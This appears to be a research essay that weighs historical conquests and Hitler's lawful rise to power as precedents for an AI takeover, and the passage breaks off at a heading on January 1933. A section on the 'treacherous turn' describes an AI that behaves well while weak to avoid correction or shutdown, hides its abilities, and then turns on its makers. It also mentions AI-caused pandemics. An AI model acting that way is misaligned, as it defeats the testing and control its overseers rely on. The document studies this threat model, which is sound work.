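Bengal was a rich province of the Mughal Empire, and by the 1750s its ruler, the nawab, was largely independent. The English East India Company traded there under special privileges. In early 1757, after a short war, the Company made peace with the nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah. Clive, who led its troops, wrote on 23 February that the two sides now had "a firm peace" and a military alliance. In articles printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, he and Admiral Charles Watson promised friendship for as long as the nawab kept the terms.

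Four months later Clive overthrew the nawab. He told the Company (Clive, in *The Battle of Plassey, 1757*) that the nawab was slow to carry out the treaty and was planning to ruin the Company with French help. Some of the nawab's principal officers then approached the British about removing him. The most senior was Mir Jafar, the army's *bakhshi*, or paymaster, and Clive secretly agreed to make him nawab. Clive was justifying an attack on an ally to his employers, so his account of the nawab's intentions calls for some caution. But he had little reason to invent the officers' approach, since it gave them some of the credit for the plan.

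The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. Clive reported that he had about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 Indian soldiers and eight cannon. He put the nawab's army at 15,000 horsemen and 35,000 foot soldiers, almost seventeen men to each of his own, with more than 40 cannon. After the two sides had exchanged cannon fire for hours, Clive's troops took some high ground near the enemy camp and stormed a corner of the camp, and the nawab's army fled. Clive lost 22 killed and 50 wounded, and estimated that about 500 of the enemy had died. History Moments (2016) gives the same total losses for Clive's side and puts the nawab's at between 500 and 600.

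Mir Jafar's troops stood aside. Clive's figures don't separate them from the men who fought, so the size of the betrayal is uncertain. The low losses suggest it was large, since an army of 50,000 does not usually collapse after losing one man in a hundred. But the betrayal can't explain the result alone, because Clive would still have been outnumbered about eight to one if half the army had stood aside, and about four to one if three-quarters had. He also had a protected position in a grove, and he thought the deaths of several senior officers had thrown the other side into confusion.

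Clive needed less from the people in the hierarchy than Pizarro did. Pizarro needed Atahualpa's officials to keep carrying out orders for months, while Clive only needed Mir Jafar's men to do nothing for a day. Mir Jafar did not have to tell them why. He could also wait to see who was winning, and if the nawab had won, he might have explained his inaction as caution.

### From the battle to tax collection

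The Company's victory at Plassey was less complete than accounts on AI forums often suggest. The Company received the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes on behalf of the Mughal emperor, in 1765, eight years after the battle. One comment under Kokotajlo's post wrongly lists it among the gains from Plassey. Clive was governor of Bengal from 1757 to 1760 and again from 1765 to 1767, according to Archives Hub, and the grant came in his second term. *Life of Robert, Lord Clive* records that he returned to England in 1760 and set out again in 1764, after the Company called on him to resume the government.

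The battle made Mir Jafar nawab. *Memoirs of the Revolution in Bengal, Anno. Dom. 1757*, published in London in 1760, describes it on the title page as the event that raised him to the government of the province. The Company gained money and great influence over him, but it still had to work through a nawab, and it ran into the same trouble as Pizarro. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who built up his own army and went to war with the Company. The Company restored Mir Jafar and in 1764 defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar. The emperor granted the Company the *diwani* the following year.

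Bengal's taxes let the Company pay its own army, so it no longer depended on the nawab's goodwill. That makes 1765 a better date than 1757 for its takeover. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Company to argue that practical control can change hands without a single dramatic coup. Bengal partly supports this. The Company gathered its powers over years, but it had to win several battles to keep them.

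### The comparison with a treacherous turn

Kokotajlo added in a comment that he also considered his cases precedents for "treacherous turns", and that Cortés and Pizarro were certainly very treacherous. Bostrom's term describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and turns on them once it is strong enough to succeed. The worry is that good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence that an AI is safe, since a dangerous one would behave well too.

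Pizarro did hide his aims, and he reversed his behaviour within minutes. But he attacked while he was still weak, when the nearby army outnumbered him by more than 200 to one, because Atahualpa was within reach. Nor was Atahualpa deceived by months of good conduct, since he had heard complaints about the Spaniards from people on their route. According to Hernando Pizarro, he told the friar, "I know well who you are, and what you have come for." His fatal error was to misjudge what the Spaniards could do. An AI that concealed its abilities would be a closer parallel than one that concealed its goals.

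Clive fits the timing better. Between the February peace and the battle, he captured the French post at Chandernagore, received 300 soldiers from Bombay and gained Mir Jafar's promise. But his letters don't show that he was already planning to depose the nawab when he made peace. He may have intended to keep the peace, then changed his mind when the officers offered him an opportunity. A similar change in an AI would also be dangerous, but it would be harder to test for, because there would be no hidden plan to find when the AI was tested.

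The conquistadors were also outsiders. The Incas had not built them, trained them or chosen them for obedience, and could not inspect them or switch them off. The makers of an AI can do all of these things, though they also tend to give it much more access than anyone would give a foreign army. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes closer cases in its section on hired soldiers. The sultans of Egypt, for example, bought boys from distant lands and raised them as a slave army, the Mamluks, whose officers later took over the state. But those officers may not have been hiding an ambition since boyhood, so the case isn't a clear example of long concealment.

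Manco Inca may be the closest match to an AI in either story, with the Spaniards in the position of its makers. They put him on the throne to serve their purposes. He fought on their side while he was weak and learned how their weapons worked. He talked his way out of confinement, prepared in secret, and attacked when he thought he was strong enough. His revolt failed. His long preparations gave the Spaniards time to notice the threat, and other people whose support he needed stayed on their side.

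### How much of this would work on a modern state

Macmillan points out that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires were easier to take over whole than the fragmented Maya of Yucatán. The Spaniards did not completely end Maya independence there until the late seventeenth century. Yucatán also had no gold to attract an army, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of centralisation. But it fits the idea that a conqueror gains most where one captive has authority over everyone.

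Most modern states are centralised but attach authority to an office instead of a person. The Incas had just fought a war over who should rule, and with Huáscar dead they had no agreed replacement for a captured emperor. The United States has a vice president and a written procedure, the Twenty-fifth Amendment, for transferring a president's powers when he can't use them. A kidnapped president could lose his authority within hours, and officers would have good reason to doubt any order he gave, so capturing him would not give the kidnappers control of the army.

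Holding a headquarters doesn't give a group command of the troops under it either. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian private army, seized the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District and sent armoured columns towards Moscow. Regular units did not follow Wagner's orders, and the group called off the march within a day.

Clive's method is harder to prevent. A modern leader also depends on a few commanders and officials, and may know only what they choose to report. Naming a deputy in advance makes the leader less valuable as a hostage, but it also identifies someone who would gain from the leader's removal. States can split their forces among commanders who don't answer to one another, so that no single commander can keep most of the army out of a fight, as Mir Jafar did. A conspiracy would then need more people and be more likely to leak, but it would still be possible. If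 all those commanders consulted the same adviser, whether a person or an AI system, the state would lose some of this protection.

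## Why the conquests succeeded: disease, weapons, allies or experience

Cortés gained power by recruiting local allies, and Pizarro by capturing an emperor. This doesn't explain why a few hundred strangers were worth having as allies, or how Pizarro's men survived long enough to capture the emperor.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. If Cortés took Mexico mainly because of smallpox, or because steel and horses made his men almost unbeatable, the conquests are poor evidence of what a group can achieve with a modest advantage.

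### Disease

The most persistent objection to the post came from Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, who argued in the comments that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the main reason for the conquests in the Americas, and that technology and strategy had little to do with them. He took this to be the consensus of historians. He also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans conquered little of it before the late nineteenth century, although in his view many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* similarly claims that Cortés could not have overcome Tenochtitlan without the smallpox epidemic, which it says reduced the city's population by 40% in a year.

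Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque won in Asia without any epidemic. He also argued that disease changes the numbers less than it seems to. If a small force takes over a region 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90% of the region's strength, it has still overcome a disadvantage of 1,000 to one, which is astonishing.

Barnett thought this understated the damage an epidemic does. He argued that a country that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command is in ruins and the survivors can't act together. Another commenter summarized this as a loss of perhaps 99.9% of the society's power, and both men accepted this summary. The conquerors' disadvantage then shrinks from 10,000 to one to ten to one. Many armies have won at those odds, so the conquests would need much less explanation.

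Both calculations start from a loss of 90%, which is far too high for 1521. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) compares Spanish accounts of the epidemic with those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Smallpox reached the mainland in April or May 1520 with the fleet of Pánfilo de Narváez, a year after Cortés had landed. It reached Tenochtitlan in September or October and lasted about sixty days there. McCaa thinks it killed between a tenth and a half of the people of central Mexico, perhaps near the middle of that range. He was answering the historian Francis Brooks, who had called it "a mild attack of smallpox" like those in Europe.

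The much larger losses came over the rest of the century. Most estimates that McCaa collected imply that the population had fallen by more than half by 1595, and by over 90% in some regions. Later epidemics, especially those of 1545 and 1576, caused much of this decline, along with forced labour, heavy tribute and damage to the land. Absolute numbers are less useful because estimates of Mexico's population before the conquest run from 4.5 million to 30 million. Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* reports that as many as 8 million people died in the outbreaks of 1520 and 1531, which is about a quarter of the highest estimate and more than the lowest.

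If smallpox had killed between a tenth and a half of the Aztecs and reduced their strength in proportion, a 10,000-fold disadvantage would still have been 5,000- to 9,000-fold. The number of deaths therefore matters far less to Kokotajlo's puzzle than whether smallpox stopped the Aztecs from acting together.

There is good evidence that smallpox did the Aztecs serious political harm. Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out of the capital, died of it after eighty days in power. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to secure their obedience. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do this, and Cortés detached the towns from Aztec control one by one. Bernal Díaz, who served under Cortés, recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight. Another veteran, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, testified that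 more than a quarter of the population had died and that the loss of so many native captains had shortened the war.

The disorganisation also made the disease more deadly. Adults and children fell ill together, so nobody could nurse the sick or make bread, and many people starved. McCaa illustrates the importance of nursing with a much later epidemic, in 1898–99. About 6% of infected Hopi who accepted care died (24 of 421), while the death rate was 74% in a settlement that refused care.

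Tenochtitlan recovered from the smallpox epidemic enough to fight. Under a new emperor, it held out for almost twelve weeks against an enormous army, and captured dozens of Spaniards in a single day more than a month into the siege. It could not have done that if its chain of command had collapsed. The epidemic also killed people on Cortés's side, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had argued for standing by him after his defeat. So smallpox seems to have damaged the Aztecs' hold on their subjects more than their ability to defend themselves.

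Most of Cortés's men were immune to smallpox, unlike their allies, because almost everyone in sixteenth-century Spain caught it as a child. When local lords died, Cortés was still alive and was consulted about their successors. Kokotajlo predicted that the Black Death had not let small groups of outsiders seize large states in Europe. He is probably right, but the comparison is not close, because no outsider in Europe was immune to the plague.

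The evidence about disease is thinner for Peru. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths there by 1532, and historians disagree about whether smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac. Whatever the cause, his death led to a war between his sons that helped Pizarro. But Barnett's argument about a ruined chain of command doesn't fit Peru well, because Pizarro benefited from one that still worked.

Kokotajlo later named two of the three histories that had led him to withdraw his caveat about "times of chaos & disruption". One was a volume containing William Prescott's 1840s accounts of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and the other was *1493*, a popular history. He could not remember the title of the third, which was about the Portuguese.

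He published his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading Prescott, and later added the results. He concluded that without smallpox Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. On that estimate, Cortés could have won without smallpox, but smallpox may still have made the difference. Both empires were in political crisis when they fell, so he had good reason to keep the caveat. Keeping it would hardly have weakened his argument, because he also thinks that wars and rebellions are common enough for an invader to find one.

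Disease may have mattered more to keeping Mexico than to winning it. In the years after 1521 the allies could still have expelled the Spaniards, but the epidemic of 1545 left far fewer people to try. Kokotajlo had predicted, with 60% confidence, that he would find evidence that disease helped the Spanish stay in control. He scored this prediction as probably wrong, but admitted that he might have forgotten to look for such evidence by that point in the book. McCaa's chronology makes the idea quite plausible. An AI that had just seized power could not count on a similar series of epidemics to weaken its former allies. Barnett suggested studying whether an AI might cause pandemics itself, but that would be an argument about one particular weapon, and Kokotajlo is trying to show that an AI would not need a special weapon.

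### Weapons

Kokotajlo describes the Aztecs and Spaniards as fairly similar on paper, both medieval, feudal civilisations. The military historian Bret Devereaux sees a far bigger gap. In an essay that a reader quoted to Kokotajlo, he put Native American armies "thousands of years behind their Old World agrarian counterparts" in military technology. He thinks any one of steel, horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined infantry formations would probably have given an invader an overwhelming advantage by itself, even without disease. Most of these were very old, so a Roman or Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. Devereaux cites the historians John Guilmartin and Wayne Lee, who also consider guns less important than pikes, horses and metal axes.

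In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviewed eight recent books on the conquests and found that they had moved away from explanations based on technology and disease. One of them, Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*, describes Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Covey considers the usual emphasis on Spanish technical superiority an uncomfortable legacy of the nineteenth century, when writers explained the conquests by race. He may well be right about where the emphasis came from, but that doesn't settle how much damage a cavalry charge did. The Incas presumably captured horses because they had seen how effective they were.

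Casualties suggest that the Spanish advantage in arms and horses was very large in some places and small in others. Pizarro lost nobody in the square at Cajamarca, but Cortés lost most of his Spaniards when he fled Tenochtitlan along a causeway, where horses were of little use. Earlier, in 1494, islanders without metal weapons on Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, had trapped a Spanish army in a ravine and killed most of it. Steel and horses could help a small force beat a much larger one on open ground, but could not protect it everywhere it had to go.

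Before reading Prescott, Kokotajlo expected steel armour to have mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. Afterwards, he reports in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he put horses first in both Mexico and Peru. Cannon were useful mainly for knocking down fortifications, and he came to think that the small warships on the lake might have been necessary for taking Tenochtitlan. He also noted that the Aztecs never quite mastered the pike, a long spear that infantry can use to stop cavalry. He thought mastering it was probably the best thing they could have done to stop the Spaniards. They needed no new material or machine to do this, but they didn't have time for the practice it required.

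In the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2020 talk, Daniel Filan asked whether armour that Aztec weapons could not pierce gave its wearers a god-like power to hurt others without being hurt. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that plenty of Spaniards died in battle. He accepted that armour had been very important. He also said the guns of the time took two minutes to reload, so the Spaniards mostly fought with swords.

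The word "modest" is a problem for Kokotajlo's argument here. He wants to show that a takeover doesn't require weapons far beyond those already in use, but steel swords, cannon and cavalry were far beyond anything in use in Mexico. To the people of Tenochtitlan, Cortés's military technology was exotic. Kokotajlo can reply that it was nowhere near as powerful as self-replicating nanobots, and that Cortés would have lost without his allies. Both points are true, and they refute the idea that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined, but they don't show that the conquerors' edge in weapons was small. The American cases are a better model for an AI with a surprising new weapon and many human supporters than for one with only ordinary weapons and good judgement.

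### Experience

Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was experience. By 1519 the Spaniards had met unfamiliar societies many times, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thinks these earlier encounters taught the conquistadors which promises they could break, what outrages people would tolerate, and how to talk their way out of danger. He prefers this explanation to the idea that they were all geniuses, because so much talent was unlikely to appear in one small part of Europe at one time.

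Pizarro is Kokotajlo's best example of the advantage of experience. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro spoke to Cortés before his expedition, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Kokotajlo lists three mistakes the Incas would not have made if they had known: they let the Spaniards through the mountain defences, Atahualpa came to the meeting with an unarmed escort, and his officials kept obeying him after his capture. Dyck's review also mentions that the Spanish had already experimented with conquest and colonisation in the Canary Islands.

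The evidence from Mexico is weaker. Kokotajlo was surprised by how good the Aztecs' intelligence gathering was, since they tracked Cortés closely from when he reached their territory. He had given 65% odds to finding that they lacked diplomatic cunning, and could not decide whether he had been right. The Aztecs also tried to exploit the Spaniards' quarrels, as Cortés exploited theirs. Díaz wrote that Moctezuma secretly sent gold and food to Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés. The attempt failed because Narváez lost, but it does not look naive.

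Relying on Prescott makes this harder to judge. A reader of the predictions objected that a book from that period was a poor guide, and Kokotajlo answered that the modern alternatives seemed even more tendentious. But Prescott's bias favors Kokotajlo's hypothesis. Dyck describes a tradition going back to Prescott in which brave, intelligent and resourceful Europeans do almost everything and local people have secondary roles. A history written that way will emphasize Spanish cunning whether or not the Spaniards were more cunning than their opponents.

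The careers of other conquistadors offer a better test. Hernando de Soto had been at Cajamarca and watched Pizarro take an emperor hostage. In 1539 he led about 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States and used the same method, seizing one chief after another to get food and porters. One of them, Tascalusa, led him to a fortified town called Mabila, where warriors were waiting in the houses. The Spaniards won the battle but lost many horses and most of their baggage. De Soto died on the Mississippi in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico. He had as much practice in this sort of conquest as almost anyone alive, but the region had no emperor whose capture would have given him control of the rest.

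Experience did not stop Pedro de Alvarado from making a reckless march. He too had seen the method work, as Cortés's deputy in Mexico, and in 1534 he took an army from Guatemala to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire. Dyck, reviewing a book on the expedition, recounts that a great many people died as the army crossed the snowbound Andes, and that the survivors found Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro had already founded a Spanish town there. Alvarado negotiated and went home.

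Cortés and Pizarro seem to have benefited from knowing more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them, but that advantage did not last. Manco Inca fought beside the Spaniards briefly and then besieged them. In Chile, a young Mapuche man named Lautaro worked as a groom for the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and learned how the cavalry fought and how quickly its horses tired. He escaped, organised an army that attacked in relays, and destroyed Valdivia's force in December 1553, killing Valdivia and his men.

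Kokotajlo suggested a later parallel in which neither side was ignorant. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, and Japan's rulers stayed well away from the Americans. Japan went on to modernise without being conquered. He put little weight on this example, since Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

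### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The campaigns of Afonso de Albuquerque should help separate these explanations. They involved no epidemic, and his enemies had steel, horses and gunpowder, sometimes with more cannon than he had. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque and the Portuguese king made a plan in 1506 to conquer strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there, and that Albuquerque completed it by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was heavily outnumbered.

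| Date | Place | What happened | How long Portugal held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1507 | Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf | The ruler agreed to pay tribute, but several captains deserted and Albuquerque left | not held |
| January 1510 | Calicut, in south-west India | The attack failed | not held |
| 1510 | Goa, in western India | Albuquerque took the city, lost it in May and retook it in November | until 1961 |
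| August 1511 | Malacca, on the strait towards China | Albuquerque took the city with about 1,200 men | until 1641 |
| March 1513 | Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea | The attack failed when the scaling ladders broke | not held |
| 1515 | Hormuz | Albuquerque returned and secured a fort | until 1622 |

The plan was still incomplete in 1513, and although Albuquerque gained several excellent ports, he never controlled the ocean's trade. He did not hold Hormuz until 1515, the year he died, and he never took Aden. Aden was essential to that control because whoever held it could block the Red Sea, the main route by which Asian spices reached Egypt and the Mediterranean. Portugal never closed that route for long, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again going through it.

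Kokotajlo also said incorrectly in the talk that the campaign involved defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles. The decisive battle of those years took place off Diu in 1509, when Albuquerque's predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, led the Portuguese against a fleet from Mamluk Egypt and its Indian allies. The Ottomans did not conquer Egypt until 1517.

Even so, the Portuguese took and kept Goa and Malacca with remarkably few men. Malacca was a rich city-state whose population far outnumbered Albuquerque's force, and its exiled sultan tried repeatedly to retake it. Local help mattered at Goa, where a Hindu sea captain named Timoja encouraged the first attack and joined it. But the Portuguese probably succeeded mainly because of their ships. According to Devereaux, local ships were built so differently that no other ship in the region could beat a Portuguese warship. Portugal used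 this superiority to make merchants buy passes and to attack ships that sailed without one.

Naval superiority also helped the Portuguese on land. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that before railways a single ship could carry as much cargo as about 4,000 horses could. A garrison in a port could therefore receive food and men by sea while the army besieging it had to bring everything overland. Because the Portuguese could choose where to attack, their enemies had to defend every port. If an attack went badly, the Portuguese could leave across open water, where their enemies could not chase them.

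Strong hulls and heavy guns are a safer explanation for Portuguese success than their sails. The same commenter argued that triangular sails gave the Portuguese a further advantage because their ships could make progress against the wind. The monsoon blows from the south-west for about half the year and from the north-east for the other half, so local merchants sailed with it and made one round trip a year. Kokotajlo looked into this and was puzzled that, if the sail was so useful, sailors who knew both the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean had not adopted it centuries earlier. The monsoon also limited the Portuguese. After losing Goa in May 1510, Albuquerque's fleet was stuck in the river below the city for more than two months because the weather kept it from getting out to sea.

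Albuquerque's conquests show that a small force can win without an epidemic. They are weaker evidence that it can win without a large technological advantage, because he had one at sea and chose targets that ships could reach. He also had the support of a state. From 1509 he was the king's governor in India, and Portugal sent out a fleet every year. He was an official carrying out his government's policy, although Kokotajlo calls all three conquests examples of non-state entities conquering states, "so to speak".

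Barnett's other reservation was that Albuquerque took trading ports and did not conquer civilisations. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo sensibly proposes counting a society as conquered once it has no realistic chance left of expelling the invaders. Goa met that standard early, but the large inland states never came close to it. Bijapur, the sultanate that lost Goa, survived until another Indian power, the Mughal Empire, conquered it in 1686. A small group with better ships can take harbours if it wants nothing more, but inland rulers may decide that a harbour isn't worth a long war, whereas they would have fought much harder for their capitals.

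### Expeditions that failed

De Soto's and Alvarado's expeditions failed against people who fought back, and so did several other well-equipped ones. This counts against part of Kokotajlo's answer to the charge of cherry-picking, which was that failures were not common and that the only ones he could recall were parties that had wandered about and starved.

Narváez was experienced, having helped to conquer Cuba. After losing his army to Cortés, he marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. He lost touch with his ships, local people harassed his column, and hunger and disease caused most of the other losses. Four survivors reached Spanish Mexico in 1536. In Yucatán, Francisco de Montejo had to abandon two invasions of Maya territory before a third campaign in the 1540s won the north of the peninsula.

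The Mapuche are a more serious counterexample because the Spaniards kept trying to conquer them. The Mapuche won a great victory in 1553 and another in 1598, after which the Spaniards abandoned all their towns south of the Biobío river. The Mapuche stayed independent until the 1880s. They suffered epidemics like other peoples of the Americas, and they faced the same steel and horses. But they had no capital to besiege or emperor to capture, and they soon bred and rode horses themselves.

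In China, the Portuguese met a different kind of opponent, a large, united state with guns and a navy. Some of them had built a fort and behaved like pirates near Canton, and in 1521 a Ming fleet drove them away. When more Portuguese ships came in 1522, the Chinese beat them again and captured two. By then Chinese officials were copying Portuguese cannon. Neither encounter was an attempt to conquer China, so they do not count as failed takeovers as de Soto's expedition does, but they show how a small European force fared against such a state. The Portuguese eventually settled at Macau in the 1550s, with Chinese permission.

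Almeida's death is a smaller example. In 1510, a year after he beat an Egyptian fleet off Diu, he landed near the Cape of Good Hope on his way home and got into a fight with Khoikhoi herders. His ships' guns could not help him on the beach, and the herders killed him and about sixty of his men with spears and stones.

Kokotajlo is right, though, that luck can't easily explain the Spaniards' record of success against large, organised American states. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada set out into the interior of Colombia in 1536 with several hundred men, reached the highlands with fewer than 200, and conquered the Muisca, who had the largest organised states in the region. If each such expedition had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of three victories in three attempts would be one in a thousand.

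But the attempts by Cortés, Pizarro and Quesada were not independent. All three men had the same kinds of weapons and horses, came from the same empire, and attacked societies that had been cut off from the Old World for thousands of years. Any cause they shared could explain all three victories. The victories are therefore much stronger evidence against luck as the explanation than against horses, and they don't particularly support cunning. In estimating how often small groups succeed, the American conquests are closer to one observation than to three. That observation can't be repeated, because there are no isolated continents left.

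Small forces did badly where power was dispersed, where their opponents had time to learn, or where a united state had comparable weapons. They did well against centralised states with discontented subjects or a disputed throne, during the first few years of contact. Kokotajlo's conclusion is consistent with this pattern, since he claims only that such takeovers happen occasionally and in mildly favourable circumstances. But "mildly" understates the advantages of Cortés and Pizarro, who had weapons their opponents had never faced, immunity to a disease that was killing local rulers, and the chance to strike before anyone understood them.

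## Gaining power through lawful office: Hitler from 1919 to 1934

Adolf Hitler had none of the advantages that Cortés and Pizarro had over the people they attacked. His opponents had the same weapons as his followers, knew the country as well as he did, and could read his aims in a book he had published. In 1919 he was a thirty-year-old corporal with no money, profession or German citizenship. By August 1934 he was head of state, head of government and supreme commander of the armed forces in one of the world's most industrialised countries. He and his followers used violence throughout, but he entered the government by lawful appointment.

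### From a beer hall to the largest party

In September 1919 the army sent Hitler to report on the German Workers' Party, a nationalist group in Munich with a few dozen members. He joined, and his speeches soon became its main attraction. In July 1921 he resigned, and came back only on condition that he become chairman with almost unlimited powers. By then the group had renamed itself the National Socialist German Workers' Party, or Nazi Party.

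Hitler first tried to seize power by a coup, in November 1923. The party's paramilitary force, the SA or storm troopers, surrounded a Munich beer hall where the heads of Bavaria's government, army and police were at a meeting. Hitler took the three men into a side room at gunpoint and made them promise to support a march on Berlin. They broke the promise as soon as they were free. The next day about 2,000 of his followers marched into the city centre, where the state police opened fire and scattered them. Pizarro had ruled through a captive for eight months, but Hitler lost control of his captives within hours, and the troops kept obeying their own commanders.

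A court sentenced Hitler to five years in prison, but he was out by Christmas 1924. Kurt Lüdecke, an early follower, later recalled Hitler telling him in prison that the party would have to hold its nose and enter parliament, and that outvoting its enemies might take longer than shooting them, but the constitution would guarantee the result. Lüdecke published this after falling out with Hitler, so the wording is uncertain. The party did concentrate on elections from then on, though the SA kept fighting in the streets.

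The Nazi Party's support is usually measured as its share of the votes cast. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) instead uses its share of all eligible voters, which is lower because some people didn't vote.

| Election to the Reichstag (parliament) | Share of votes cast | Share of eligible voters | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
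| May 1928 | 2.6% | about 2% | 12 of 491 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 15% | 107 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 26.5% | 196 of 584 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 38.7% | 288 of 647 |

The Nazis never won a majority, even in March 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor and the police were arresting his opponents. Hitler ran for president in spring 1932 and lost the final round to Paul von Hindenburg by 37% to 53%.

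### Depression and deadlock

In 1928, after Hitler had been campaigning for almost nine years, his party won less than 3 percent of the vote. Germany's economy then collapsed. National product fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932, and by early 1932 about six million people were registered as unemployed.

King and colleagues tried to determine which voters turned to the Nazis. The ballot was secret, so they had to compare election results with census figures for 681 precincts. These figures put certain limits on the answer. For example, if a precinct had 635 Nazi voters and 247 domestic workers, between 0 and 247 of the domestic workers voted Nazi. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the most likely number within those limits.

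The largest swing to the Nazis came from people who were poor but unlikely to lose their work, such as shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers and relatives who helped in a family business. This swing was strongest in Protestant areas. The unemployed supported the Nazis less than the average voter did and turned mainly to the Communists. King and colleagues conclude that Germans voted much as people elsewhere do in a slump, by leaving the established parties for an opposition party whose programme suited them.

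King and colleagues' most striking estimate is for self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment. In July 1932, this group's estimated support for the Nazis was slightly more than 60 percentage points above the national 31%, which means that over nine in ten voted Nazi. The exact size of the swing is hard to take literally, though its direction is more believable. For each table of occupations and parties, the method has to estimate 24 independent unknowns from 11 known totals, and King and colleagues warn that no such method can be certain.

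The slump also broke the parliamentary system. In *A treinta días del poder* (2025), a Spanish edition of his 1996 book *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, the historian Henry Ashby Turner dates the breakdown to 1930, when the moderate parties could not agree on how to pay for unemployment benefits. Decisive power then passed to President Hindenburg, a First World War field marshal. The constitution let him issue emergency decrees, and he used them to support chancellors who had no majority. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg signed around sixty emergency decrees.

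From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists, who both wanted to abolish the republic, together held more than half the seats, so nobody could form a majority without one of them. A chancellor could govern without a majority as long as he had Hindenburg's support. This meant that someone seeking the office had far fewer people to win over.

Economic trouble helped similar parties elsewhere. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* finds that support for right-wing parties hostile to the political system depended on the voting system and on how the economy had done over the longer run, rather than in a bad year or two. Germany's voting system gave a party roughly one seat for every 60,000 votes, so the Nazis got into the Reichstag with 2.6% of the vote. But the United States suffered a slump about as deep and kept its constitution, so economic collapse alone doesn't explain Hitler's rise.

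### Clubs, members and storm troopers

When voters began to leave the established parties, the Nazis already had a national organisation that could recruit them. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) reports that the party had chapters in more than 1,000 places. By January 1933 it had 850,000 members, about as many as the Social Democrats and nearly three times as many as the Communists. Members paid dues, campaigned and talked to their neighbours.

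Satyanath and colleagues tested whether ordinary social clubs helped the Nazi Party recruit. They counted 22,127 clubs in the 1920s directories of 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious ones. Almost half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' associations. They compared each town's club density, the number of clubs per head, with the records of 9,169 residents who had joined the party between 1925 and January 1933. The rate of joining was 27% higher in towns with club density above the median than in the other towns. After adjusting for religion, town size and the share of industrial workers, a one standard deviation increase in club density was associated with at least 15% faster entry into the party.

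Clubs gave party members an audience that already trusted them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazis in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow club members. In towns with no party chapter, a lone Nazi with four or more club connections was 18 times more likely to found one than a lone Nazi with no club connections.

Towns with many clubs might have been more nationalist to begin with. To check this, Satyanath and colleagues used the density of clubs in the 1860s, many of which had grown out of the democratic movement of 1848. Towns with many clubs then still tended to have many in the 1920s, and the link with Nazi recruitment held. This makes local sympathy for Nazi ideas a less likely explanation. But the link disappeared in the German states with more stable governments, so clubs seem to have sped up recruitment only where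 government was less stable. Clubs also can't explain most of the party's growth, because membership rose thirtyfold from about 27,000 at the end of 1925, far more than an advantage of 15% or even 27% could account for.

By the start of 1933 the SA had over 400,000 men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000. An army war game in 1932 assumed that the army would face Nazis and Communists at the same time, along with a general strike and a threat from Poland. Satyanath and colleagues write that the exercise showed the SA had a good chance of winning a civil war, but it was less favourable to the SA than that suggests, because the SA was only one of the threats. The result gave the army's political chief, General Kurt von Schleicher, a reason to look for a deal with the Nazis instead of suppressing them.

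### The decision in January 1933

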